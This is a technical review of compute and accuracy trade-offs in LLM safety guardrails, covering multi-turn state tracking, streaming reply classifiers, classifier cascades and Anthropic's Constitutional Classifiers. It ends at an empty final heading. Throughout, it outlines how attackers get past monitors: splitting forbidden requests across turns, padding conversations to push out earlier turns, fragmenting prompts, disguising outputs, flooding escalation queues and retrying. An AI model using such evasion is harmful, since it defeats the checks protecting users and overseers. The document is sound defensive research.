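*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes conversations that are harmful as a whole but pass checks on individual turns, because each turn scores below the threshold when judged alone. A user might split a forbidden procedure into narrow technical questions, press the chatbot repeatedly until it stops refusing, or collect individually harmless facts that together reveal where a person lives.

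Truncation, which keeps only the most recent turns, catches some of these cases. An attacker can defeat it by adding harmless turns until the earlier ones drop out. It also works badly with caching, because removing the oldest turn changes the start of the text. If a guardrail keeps the last ten turns of the example, each reply check after turn 10 reads 2,000 tokens, while a check with the full history cached reads 200. Dropping several turns at once would make these full rereads less frequent.

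A summary can cover the whole conversation, but a model has to write it. At 7.8 ms per token, an 8B model takes about 0.8 seconds to write a 100-token summary, and the summary may leave out the detail that made the conversation harmful.

Mishra and colleagues instead keep a few numbers for each conversation that track how far the topic has drifted from the start, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often. A small network turns these numbers into a risk score. On three-turn conversations written by people, the network had an AUROC of 0.919. Of two models that read the full text, the 0.6B Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and Llama Guard 3-1B scored 0.695. The harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in style may have inflated all three scores.

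*THRD* (2026) describes a related method that raises the risk score for the next turn if a reply might help an attacker.

Another option is to use the guarded model's cache. *Prefix Probing* (2025) describes a check that adds short test phrases to the end of the cached conversation. Ten five-token phrases would add 50 tokens, whether the conversation has 200 tokens or 20,000. Like a probe, this method needs access to the guarded model.

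### Defensive M2S

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) compresses conversations much further. Its "multi-turn to single-turn" (M2S) method deletes the chatbot's replies and puts all the user's messages into one prompt, as a list with hyphens, a numbered list or lines of Python code.

Kim fine-tuned three 8B guardrail models on 779 conversations with an average of 10.6 user messages and tested them mainly on SafeDialBench, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks. The two list formats cut the average input from about 3,100 to 175 tokens, which would reduce the minimum reading time on an A100 from 160 to 9 ms. The table gives recall in percent.

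| Guardrail model | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

Kim's main result is for Qwen3Guard with hyphens, where recall rose by 39 points while the number of tokens fell by 94.6%. In the other eight combinations, recall fell by 11 to 58 points. Qwen3Guard's recall was 60 points lower with numbers instead of hyphens, although the messages were the same, so compression alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

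The main test's results also include no false positive rate, so the model with 93.8% recall may flag most conversations. The baseline looks doubtful too, because Qwen3Guard scored exactly 54.9% on full conversations in all three training runs, which would be very unlikely if training had changed the model.

A smaller test did include harmless conversations, with 93 of them alongside 102 attacks. Llama Guard with hyphens wrongly flagged one harmless conversation and caught 98% of the attacks. The same combination caught only 24% on SafeDialBench, so an operator could not rely on either detection rate for a new kind of attack.

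Kim also reports a 93-fold reduction in training tokens, from 15.7 million to 169,000. Almost half of the 15.7 million were used to generate chatbot replies. The rest come from training on every partial version of each conversation, while the compressed models trained on only one version. Much of the reduction would therefore be possible without compression.

Kim acknowledges that deleting the replies can hide the moment when a chatbot starts to comply. Without the replies, the guardrail can check only what users ask, so the service still needs an output check.

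### Holding a reply or checking it in chunks

A chatbot that writes 50 tokens per second takes ten seconds to produce a 500-token reply. If the service holds the reply until a guardrail has checked all of it, the user sees nothing for those ten seconds.

Checking a reply in chunks shortens the wait. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* describes software that by default checks 200 tokens at a time, together with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. The user sees each chunk before the software checks it, so up to 200 harmful tokens can appear. If the operator sets the software to check each chunk before showing it, the user waits four seconds for the first chunk at the speed above. Either way, each check covers only 250 tokens, so it can miss harmful content spread across a longer part of the reply.

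*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses much smaller chunks, each about a sentence long. The chatbot writes the next chunk into a hidden buffer while the guardrail checks the text so far. The paper's average reply has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check takes 36 ms. Pausing the chatbot for every check would add 576 ms to the reply. Checking in parallel adds only the 36 ms of the final check, as long as the chatbot takes longer to write a chunk than the guardrail takes to check one. At 320 tokens per second, the chatbot writes chunks faster than the guardrail can check them, and the added delay rises to 102.5 ms.

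A single check at the end also adds 36 ms, but the user has to wait for the whole reply. At 20 tokens per second, that takes eight seconds, while the first checked sentence would arrive in about half a second.

Frequent checks take more GPU time, even when users don't notice a delay, because each one loads all the weights again. With an 8B model on an A100, checking a 160-token reply once takes about 8 ms, checking it 16 times takes about 125 ms, and checking it after every token takes about 1.25 seconds. Checking many conversations in one batch spreads the loading time across them.

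### Qwen3Guard's streaming version

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a streaming version of the guardrail that scores every token. It works as follows:

1. The service sends the user's prompt to the chatbot and the guardrail at the same time. The guardrail judges the prompt at its last token.
2. The service passes each token of the reply to the guardrail, which keeps its own cache and never rereads earlier text.
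3. Two small classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies, turn the guardrail's hidden state **h** into probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". They use **x** = LayerNorm(*W*₁**h**), which keeps the values in a standard range, and then **p** = softmax(*W*₂**x**), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ come from training.
4. The system flags the reply only if two tokens in a row are unsafe or controversial, so one stray score cannot stop it.

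The model doesn't generate a written verdict, and its computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the reply. The standard version would have to reprocess the reply so far at every check. For a 1,024-token reply checked every 32 tokens, it would process 16,896 tokens in total.

Training requires a label for every token, but most data sets have only one label per reply. To find where the harm begins, the Qwen team cut each harmful reply off after every token and had several models complete it. If at least 85% of the completions were unsafe or controversial, a large language model then judged the unfinished text alone, because models sometimes turn a harmless opening into a harmful reply. The first token flagged by both tests marked the start of the harm, and all later tokens got the harmful label. This takes a lot of computation, since a 300-token reply would need 3,000 completions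 at ten per token.

The next table compares average F1 for the standard and streaming versions, with the better of strict and loose mode for each test set.

| Test sets | 0.6B, standard → streaming | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 88.1 → 86.3 | 89.3 → 89.1 | 90.0 → 88.3 |
| English replies | 82.0 → 79.2 | 83.7 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 81.1 |
| Prompts in 40 languages | 74.8 → 64.4 | 81.6 → 80.2 | 85.0 → 82.7 |
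| Replies in 17 languages | 74.2 → 70.6 | 78.1 → 75.5 | 77.6 → 75.8 |

The Qwen team attributes the loss of about two points to the streaming version seeing only part of the text. That cannot explain the losses on prompts, which both versions read in full. The smallest model loses 10 points on multilingual prompts, so the change from written verdicts to small classifiers probably lowers accuracy too.

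Annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies to measure how quickly the guardrail detected harm. Its first flag fell within that sentence in 86% of cases. When replies also included the chatbot's reasoning, the guardrail detected the harm within 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases.

These figures were measured with no limit on false alarms. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) retested the 0.6B version on the 813 replies, using thresholds that flagged at most 5% or 1% of a set of safe replies.

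| | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies detected | 84.7% | 61.0% |
| First flag within the unsafe part | 77.1% | 43.3% |
| Median delay after the harm begins | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |
| False alarms on a different set of safe replies | 8.6% | 1.9% |

At the stricter limit, the guardrail misses 39% of unsafe replies and takes more than twice as long to react. A service that can accept a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% will probably miss even more.

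Scoring every token can also slow the chatbot down. When Zibakhsh and colleagues ran the guardrail on the same GPU as a chatbot of equal size, the time per token rose by 84% to 89%. Their system, ToRA, avoids most of this slowdown by adding adapters to the upper half of the chatbot. ToRA loads each weight once and uses it for both writing and checking, whereas LoRA-Guard processes the text a second time. In a 4,000-token conversation, ToRA increases the arithmetic by about 41% but the time by only 3% to 4%, because a GPU serving one user has idle arithmetic units. This advantage would shrink on a busy server, where batching already keeps those units occupied. ToRA detected 83.6% and 59.5% of unsafe replies at the two limits, close to the separate guardrail's rates.

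### Detecting harm from the first 18% of a reply

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), a classifier that stops harmful replies after an average of 18% of their tokens. Its training set, FineHarm, contains 29,000 prompts and replies in which a language model labelled each sentence. Within harmful sentences, a simple rule marked content words such as nouns and verbs as harmful and words such as prepositions as harmless.

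During training, one part of SCM scores each token and another scores the whole reply. The loss combines three errors:

loss = α × *L*_token + (1 − α) × *L*_reply + β × *L*_logic

*L*_logic = −log(1 − *c* + *c* × *m*)

Here *c* is the probability that the whole reply is harmful and *m* is the highest score of any token. The last term is large when SCM gives the whole reply a high probability of harm but gives every token a low score. In use, only the token scorer runs, and the system stops the reply after *k* tokens are classified as harmful. As *k* rises from 1 to 10, precision increases from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall falls from 0.99 to 0.91.

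For comparison, the team trained ordinary classifiers on complete replies and then applied them to unfinished ones. The table gives macro-averaged F1.

| Model size | Ordinary classifier, complete reply | Ordinary classifier, unfinished reply | SCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The largest ordinary classifier did worst on unfinished text, wrongly flagging 37% of harmless replies. An SCM of the same size wrongly flagged 2.3%, which is still too many for most live services.

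The 18% applies only to harmful replies. SCM has to read harmless replies to the end, so in a service where one request in 10,000 is harmful, early stopping saves almost no compute. Its benefit is that users see less of a harmful reply. Harmful replies in FineHarm average about 415 words, so 18% is still about 75 words.

The test data also make early detection easy. Almost half of the sentences in harmful replies are harmful, and the harmful words are spread evenly from start to finish. The prompts also help, since 99% of the harmful replies answer harmful prompts, and guessing from the type of prompt alone would be right 78.5% of the time. A reply that turns harmful only in its last paragraph would be a much harder test.

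Streaming classifiers may stop some replies before any harm appears. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, marked where the harm begins in 300 replies and found that SCM and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard often flagged them too early, apparently because of single keywords. This does no damage in a harmful reply, but the same tendency causes false alarms in harmless ones. *FreoStream* (2026) likewise lists blocking sensitive but harmless text as a major weakness of streaming guardrails, along with weaker protection against jailbreaks.

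### Why whole-reply labels are a poor guide to the beginning

As with probes, if every token is given the label of the whole reply, a classifier learns to flag harmless openings. In FineHarm, this labeling would be wrong for about two-thirds of the words in harmful replies.

Training with the label only at the last token avoids these errors, but the classifier then never learns how to score an unfinished reply. Zibakhsh and colleagues trained ToRA this way and detected 19.9% of unsafe replies at the 5% limit. With labels at 128 more positions in each reply, they detected 83.5%. F1 on complete replies, the usual benchmark score, stayed near 81.5 in both cases and so would not have shown the difference.

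Yu and colleagues found a smaller effect when they added unfinished replies to SentGuard's training data. The share of harmful WildGuardTest replies that it caught within two sentences rose from 61% to 89%. Without such training, a guardrail can also flag too much unfinished text as harmful. The standard 8B Qwen3Guard, applied after each sentence, wrongly flagged 45% of safe replies in a test that included chatbots' reasoning, compared with 13% for the streaming version.

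Streaming guardrails may not need training labels for each token. *Kelp* (2025) describes one that learns only from whole-reply labels and has a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard's streaming version on most of the data sets in its comparison. But this is weak evidence about how early it detects unsafe content, because the ToRA experiment shows that F1 can stay the same while early detection collapses.

### Text the user has already seen

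Users can copy text from the screen before the service removes it, but a short buffer reduces this risk. At the 1% limit, Qwen3Guard's streaming version has a median delay of 17 tokens, so a 20-token buffer would hide the start of the harmful text in at least half of the cases the model detects. At 50 tokens per second, this buffer delays the display by 0.4 seconds. A longer buffer would hide the start in more of the cases that are detected late, but no buffer helps with the 39% of unsafe replies that the guardrail never flags.

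## Cascades that send only doubtful cases to a larger classifier

In a cascade, a small, fast classifier screens all traffic and passes doubtful cases to a large one. The small classifier alone would miss a lot of harmful content when false alarms have to be rare, and running the large one on every message would take too much compute. On fixed test sets, the best cascades have cut the compute for checking more than tenfold with little or no loss of accuracy. They offer less protection against attackers who adapt, because the large classifier never receives a harmful request that the small one confidently classifies as safe.

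Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 object detector by Viola and Jones, in which a first layer used little computation to reject most candidates and only the ambiguous ones got more intensive processing.

### Average cost and delay

The average cost of checking an item is

cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the small classifier, *c*₂ the cost of the large one, and *e* the escalation rate, the share of traffic that the small classifier passes on. Suppose the two classifiers need 1% and 25% of the guarded model's compute and 5% of traffic escalates. The overhead is then 1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%, which is 9% of what the large classifier would need to check everything.

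Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use the same formula but count only harmless traffic in *e*, because harmful requests are a negligible share of normal use. The escalation rate is then the small classifier's false positive rate. An operator willing to accept an overhead of 2% can escalate (2 − 1) ÷ 25 = 4% of traffic, and can use a log of unlabelled scores to find the threshold that 4% of ordinary requests exceed.

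The table gives the overhead when a 25% classifier stands behind either a small text classifier or a probe.

| Escalation rate | Text classifier first (1%) | Probe first (0.001%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.13% | 0.13% |
| 5% | 2.25% | 1.25% |
| 20% | 6% | 5% |
| 100% | 26% | 25% |

When a probe screens traffic first, nearly all the compute goes to running the larger classifier on escalated cases. Screening with the text classifier instead saves compute only if it catches as much harm and the share of traffic it escalates is at least 4 percentage points lower.

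The formula also gives the mean delay, which can mislead. If the small classifier takes 10 ms, the large one takes 800 ms and 5% of requests escalate, the mean is 50 ms. But 95% of requests take 10 ms and the rest take 810 ms. Once more than 1% of requests escalate, the p99 latency depends on the large classifier.

### One threshold or two

In the simplest cascade, the small classifier allows everything below its threshold and the large one decides the rest. The system flags an item only if both classifiers flag it, so

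recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂

false positive rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

where *r*₂ and *f*₂ apply only to the items that reach the large classifier. If the small classifier passes on 95% of the harm and the large one catches 90% of that, the cascade catches 85.5%. Even a perfect large classifier could not raise this above 95%.

In a cascade, the small classifier can use a much looser threshold than it could alone, because its false alarms use extra compute but don't block anyone. Reflection AI's probe could run as a first stage at its 5% setting, where it caught 94% of harmful conversations instead of 80%.

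A two-threshold cascade also lets the small classifier block clearly harmful items on its own. It allows items that score below τ₁, blocks those above τ₂ and escalates the rest. In the following invented example, the large classifier catches 90% of the harmful items it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Score from the small classifier | Share of harmless items | Share of harmful items | One threshold | Two thresholds |
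|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 94.95% | 5% | Allow | Allow |
| Middle | 5% | 35% | Escalate | Escalate |
| High | 0.05% | 60% | Escalate | Block |
| **Recall** | | | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| **False positive rate** | | | 0.05% | 0.10% |

The second threshold raises recall by 6 points and doubles the false positive rate. In a service with 100 harmful requests in a million, it would stop six more harmful requests and block about 500 more harmless ones. It saves almost no compute, because few requests score that high. It is also less useful if the large classifier rarely misses clear harm. In both designs, the 5% of harmful requests that score low get through.

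### Choosing the thresholds

One simple method is to take the small classifier's usual threshold and escalate everything within a certain distance of it on either side. Kramár and colleagues call this suboptimal and let the two thresholds move separately:

1. They sort the validation items by the probe's score and start with a cascade that escalates all of them.
2. From the lowest score upwards, they calculate how much the total error changes if the probe allows the *k* lowest items by itself: *L*(*k*) = Σ (error if the probe allows item *i* − error if the large model judges it).
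3. They do the same from the highest score downwards for items that the probe would block.
4. They repeatedly move whichever threshold adds the least error for each call to the large model that it saves.

The team weights the errors as in its other tests. Some terms in the sum are negative because the probe correctly classifies some items that the large model gets wrong. Leaving those items to the probe reduces both computation and error.

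To meet a budget exactly, a service might have to switch at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by resending a prompt until it gets the more favourable pair. The setting with the lowest error never needs this switching.

### Why a cascade can beat its larger member

Suppose a large classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a small classifier in front of it passes on 99% of harmful traffic and 5% of harmless traffic. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the large classifier receives only one in twenty of the harmless inputs it would wrongly flag. The combined false positive rate is then 0.005%, while recall falls only to 89.1%. The operator can lower the large classifier's threshold until the combined false positive rate is back at 0.1%, which may raise recall above the original 90%.

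If both classifiers wrongly flag the same harmless texts, the cascade lowers recall and leaves the false positive rate at 0.1%. A probe and a text classifier are therefore a more promising pair than two sizes of one model family trained on the same data.

### Predicting when the large classifier will help

A small classifier's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to what it should escalate. The large classifier may be just as wrong on a doubtful item, and the small one may be confidently wrong on an item that the large one would get right. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, trained a separate router to predict when escalation helps. Its training label for each item is

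*t* = 1 if the small model is wrong and the large model is right, otherwise 0

The small model was Llama Guard 3-1B and the large one was Llama Guard 3-8B. The router was a three-layer network that read the small model's hidden state at the last token, so it added very little computation. Useful examples with *t* = 1 were scarce, so the team had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training item.

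On the replies in WildGuardMix, the small model has an F1 of 0.670 and the large model 0.709. A perfect router would reach 0.815 while using the large model's verdict for only 5.3% of items. It would beat the large model by keeping the small model's verdict wherever only the small model is right.

The actual router falls well short of that. The table gives the average F1 on six test sets and the total time to process the 5,083 ToxicChat prompts in batches of eight on an A100.

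| Method | Average F1 | Time for ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| 1B model alone | 0.672 | 33 s |
| Escalate a random half | 0.709 | 113 s |
| Escalate if the 1B model is uncertain | 0.739 | 94 s |
| The same, after calibrating the 1B model | 0.750 | 123 s |
| Trained router | 0.755 | 75 s |
| 8B model alone | 0.750 | 149 s |

The uncertainty rule escalates an item when the entropy of the small model's verdict exceeds 0.5 bits, which happens when the estimated probability of harm is between about 11% and 89%. This makes it a two-threshold cascade, and the router is both more accurate and faster. With calibration, which corrects overconfident probabilities, the rule was as accurate as the 8B model but saved less than a fifth of the time.

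The router escalated 19.7% of items on average and halved the running time compared with the 8B model. The formula for expected running time predicted a saving of nearly 60%. The saving may have fallen short because the escalated items only partly filled the 8B model's batches. At this escalation rate, the router could not have saved more than predicted, because the 1B model alone takes more than a fifth of the 8B model's time.

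Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On ToxicChat, the published precision and recall imply that the 1B model wrongly flagged about 15% of harmless prompts and the cascade about 5%. The cascade would still be unusable for blocking live traffic. It also did worse than the 8B model on OpenAI's moderation set (0.765 versus 0.789) and on XSTest (0.891 versus 0.904). Both sets resemble the router's training data less closely than WildGuardMix does.

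Lee and colleagues also tried routers that read hidden states from earlier layers of the small model. Two of these versions predicted the label *t* more accurately but sent only about 11% of items to the large model, and average F1 fell to between 0.73 and 0.74. So a router can predict *t* better and still make the whole system less accurate. Giving the router the large model's hidden states improved its predictions, but computing them made the cascade slower than the large model alone.

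These figures come from a corrected version of the study. The original code formatted some of the small model's inputs wrongly, so the team repeated every experiment and found that the main conclusions stayed the same.

### Probes in front of a large model

A probe uses so little compute that a cascade can save far more than SafeRoute did. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this with a second-stage text classifier as large as the guarded model. They tried each of their classifiers that needed less compute as the first stage and varied the share of prompts it escalated. The system treated all other prompts as harmless.

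The moving-average probe and the single retrained layer worked best. Both cut compute to less than a tenth of the large classifier's without a significant loss of accuracy. The retrained layer is assumed to use 4.25% of the large classifier's compute, and the probe 0.1%. To stay under a tenth in total, a cascade can therefore escalate up to 5.75% of prompts with the retrained layer or 9.9% with the probe. Under a 5% limit, these shares fall to 0.75% and 4.9%, which explains why the probe was the best choice when compute was so limited, although it is less accurate on its own.

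The saving looks large partly because the starting point used so much compute. The cascade uses a tenth as much, which still adds about 10% to the guarded model's compute. A mid-sized text classifier adds the same amount, but the cascade is as accurate as the largest one. It would probably add less in ordinary use, because many of the harmless test prompts sound dangerous and so are escalated more often than everyday requests.

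Some of the cascades scored slightly higher than the large classifier alone. The researchers attribute this to uncorrelated errors between the two classifiers. They suggest the system could do even better if it combined both scores, or if the smaller classifier could also block clearly harmful cases.

Kramár and colleagues tested that last design by pairing their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Alone, the probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and Flash had 2.04%. The cascade had a lower error than either, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every input.

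Which prompts the probe passes to Flash matters more than how many it passes. If it had passed a random 8% of prompts, the error would have fallen only to about 2.59%. The cascade did much better because the probe's mistakes cluster among the prompts it is uncertain about, and Flash often classifies those correctly.

The paper gives an escalation rate of about 8% for the setting with the lowest error, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. A cost of one-fiftieth of Flash's would imply a rate of 2% if all prompts cost the same. The one-fiftieth figure may come from a different setting, or the escalated prompts may be shorter than average. An operator planning capacity should allow for the 8% rate, which would still cut the cost to about a twelfth of Flash's.

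The small accuracy advantage over Flash is also uncertain, and much less well established than the large cost saving. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, mainly because a different set of training runs could have produced a noticeably better or worse probe. The team also drew the cost curve by trying many thresholds on the test data, which makes its lowest point look somewhat too good.

Cascades with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage did better than those with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the cost estimates favored Pro by leaving out its reasoning tokens. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to either model increased the error, because the model began to overturn the probe's correct decisions.

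### Cascades in use

In OpenAI's biological threat cascade for GPT-5, a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines what kind of biological content the reply contains and whether the user may see it. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm, so the fast classifier can catch nearly all conversations about biology. The second stage is needed because, as OpenAI notes, an answer on the same topic may be safe in general terms but dangerous in detail.

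The drawback is that every harmless biology question goes to the reasoning model. If 1% of conversations concerned biology and the reasoning model used as much compute as the guarded model, this would add about 1% to compute. In 2025, OpenAI reported that the monitor for its ChatGPT agent had 84% recall on one test set. If that figure covers only the reasoning model, the two stages together have lower recall.

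A topic filter saves less in cybersecurity, because so many people use chatbots for programming. If the filter sent a fifth of traffic to the same reasoning model, that model would add 20% overhead. OpenAI has had to screen general traffic for cyber misuse since early 2026, when GPT-5.4 Thinking became its first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cyber capability, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company added classifiers that read the model's activations with GPT-5.6.

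OpenAI also escalates by account. For users it considers high-risk, its monitors read more context and the model refuses a wider range of requests. By contrast, OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised actions, which the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says has a "significant compute cost". When this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action, which makes the user the last stage of the cascade. If the task is running through the API, it stops without this review.

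DoorDash uses a cascade to moderate chat on its delivery marketplace. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how the cascade replaced a costly pipeline that sent everything to a language model. Fast in-house models now filter the obvious cases, and a language model scores the rest on several scales. Staff can change the rules without writing code and test the changes on past messages first. The system handles millions of messages a day, and Pereira credits it with fewer safety incidents and shorter delays. This is good evidence that the design is practical at scale, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because incidents can fall for other reasons.

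### Confident misses

Harm that the small classifier scores as clearly safe never gets a second check, which is how GuardChain missed most attacks from unfamiliar sources.

Operators can look for such misses by sending a random sample of allowed traffic to the large classifier. This takes little compute but finds few misses when harm is rare. In a service with a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, a small classifier with a recall of 90% misses ten a day. A random check of one request in a thousand would find one of these misses about every 100 days. Testing the small classifier alone on a separate set of known attacks is more informative, especially if the attacks are of a kind absent from its training data.

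### Sudden rises in escalation

An average escalation rate can hide short periods when the large classifier is overloaded. Suppose a service normally escalates 5% of its traffic and has enough GPUs to escalate 10%. A news event, a new product or a coordinated attack then pushes the rate to 15% for an hour. The day's average rises only to 5.4%, but the large classifier can't keep up with a third of the requests escalated during that hour.

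Operators have to decide in advance what happens to doubtful requests when the large classifier's queue is full. Holding them makes users wait, and blocking them causes false alarms. Allowing them would let an attacker flood the service with doubtful but harmless prompts, then send a harmful one while the queue is full. A reasonable fallback is to let the small classifier decide alone, with a stricter threshold, until the queue clears. Operators should also track the escalation rate by the minute and test the large classifier at several times its usual load.

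### Attackers who adapt

None of the cascade results above come from attacks on the cascade itself. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a small loss of quality in the first stage could help attackers a great deal, because an attacker only has to get the weaker classifier to rate a prompt as harmless. In a one-threshold cascade, getting past either classifier is enough. If a service instead ran both classifiers on everything and blocked whatever either one flagged, an attacker would have to get past both. That would incur the full 26% overhead from the earlier example and combine the two classifiers' false alarms.

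Attackers can also simply try again. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests to get past both a monitor and Gemini's own refusals. A single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time, and 26% after the team had optimised the attacker's instructions. Letting the attacker learn from up to ten rounds of feedback worked no better than repeating the first attempt. If *p* is the chance of success for one attempt and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

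1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods, including the cascade, do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A cascade can reduce the compute needed for accurate checks, but a service also has to detect accounts that keep probing it. For example, it could send all of an account's traffic to the large classifier after several doubtful requests.

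## How Anthropic cut the overhead of its Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are one of the few production cascades that people have attacked directly. The company has published the extra compute, refusals and results of paid attacks for four successive versions. From the first version to the last, the extra compute fell by a factor of 29 and refusals fell by about a third. The last version probably resists attacks at least as well as the first, but attackers found so few weaknesses that this remains uncertain.

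### The 2025 system

To train its classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content, and a language model generates training examples from it. Sharma and colleagues first used this method to build a prototype that blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The prototype's classifiers were as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, and their thresholds were so strict that the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

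Paid red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype. None of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. One apparent success was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

To make a more practical version, the team trained both classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, described harmless content in more detail and recalibrated the thresholds. The team estimated that this version added 23.7% to the guarded model's compute, based on costs per token applied to a random sample of real queries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to do the same job without special training, used more compute, refused more conversations and stopped fewer jailbreaks.

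In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. This was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's 2025 announcement. Chance alone could produce a difference this large if the model refuses about 1% or more of conversations without the classifiers, so the true rise could be close to zero or twice as large. The 0.38-point figure also applies only to a version that covered chemical weapons. With rules for all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the same method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic.

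In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But in a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants got past at least one of the eight questions, making more than 300,000 chats between them. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one by using a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic could have saved compute by using smaller classifiers, but this would have reduced safety. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same false positive rate.

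### One classifier for prompt and reply

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues began their 2026 study with a similar pair of classifiers, one for prompts and a smaller one for replies. Further attacks showed that an attacker could get a forbidden request past the input classifier by scattering it in fragments through a long, harmless text, and could get the answer past the output classifier by having the model disguise it.

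These tricks also make the guarded model less capable. When the team applied two of them to a difficult science exam, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Since the loss varies so much, attackers can probably find tricks that weaken the model less.

The team therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which raised the safeguard's compute by 50%. The exchange classifier needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when it was also given the reply.

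### Two stages, then a probe

The third system was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first screened all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to the second, a newer classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The first used about a third as much compute as the second, and the team set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

In the fourth system, a probe took over the first stage. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines the logits of both:

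*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives a logit of 4 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 0.85 and the system blocks the exchange. If the classifier gives −6 instead, the final score is −0.5 and the system allows the exchange. In a simple cascade, the second classifier would have allowed both. Here, the probe can override the classifier when the classifier is only mildly confident.

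The probe and a text classifier combined missed fewer of the recorded test attacks than either did alone, and weighting their scores equally worked almost as well as the best weighting. Averaging the scores of two text classifiers helped much less, because their mistakes are more alike.

The table compares the four systems, with compute relative to the first system's overhead. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

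| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0088 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

### Where the savings came from

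Cunningham and colleagues say the last system uses over 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. It uses 29 times less than the original pair of classifiers. Part of each reduction comes from newer base models and better engineering, which would have reduced the compute needed for any design.

According to the published figures, the first stage of the third system uses 21.4 of the 27.8 units of compute, or 77%. The remaining 6.4 units go to running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on a tenth of the traffic, so running it on all traffic would take about 64 units. The fourth system gives the same estimate, since 3.5 units for 5.5% of the traffic also works out to about 64 for all of it.

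| Change | Relative compute afterwards |
|---|---|
| Older exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 |
| Newer classifier and better engineering | about 64 |
| Small text classifier in front, 10% escalated | 27.8 |
| Probe in place of the small text classifier, 10% escalated | about 6.4 |
| Escalation rate reduced to 5.5% | 3.5 |

By this calculation, the newer classifier and the engineering cut compute by a factor of 2.3. The study reports a factor of 3 for the updated second-stage classifier, which would put the second row at 50. The figures may differ because escalated exchanges are longer than average. The cascade design accounts for a further factor of 14 to 18, depending on which figure is used.

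The text cascade alone only about halved the compute, because its first stage still had to process everything. The largest reduction came from replacing that stage with a probe.

On recorded attacks, the combination of probe and classifier beat the Haiku 4.5 classifier with a hundredth of the compute. A saving that large would require an escalation rate of about 1%. The rate in production is higher, which reduces the saving to about 18-fold.

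### Is the overhead really 1%?

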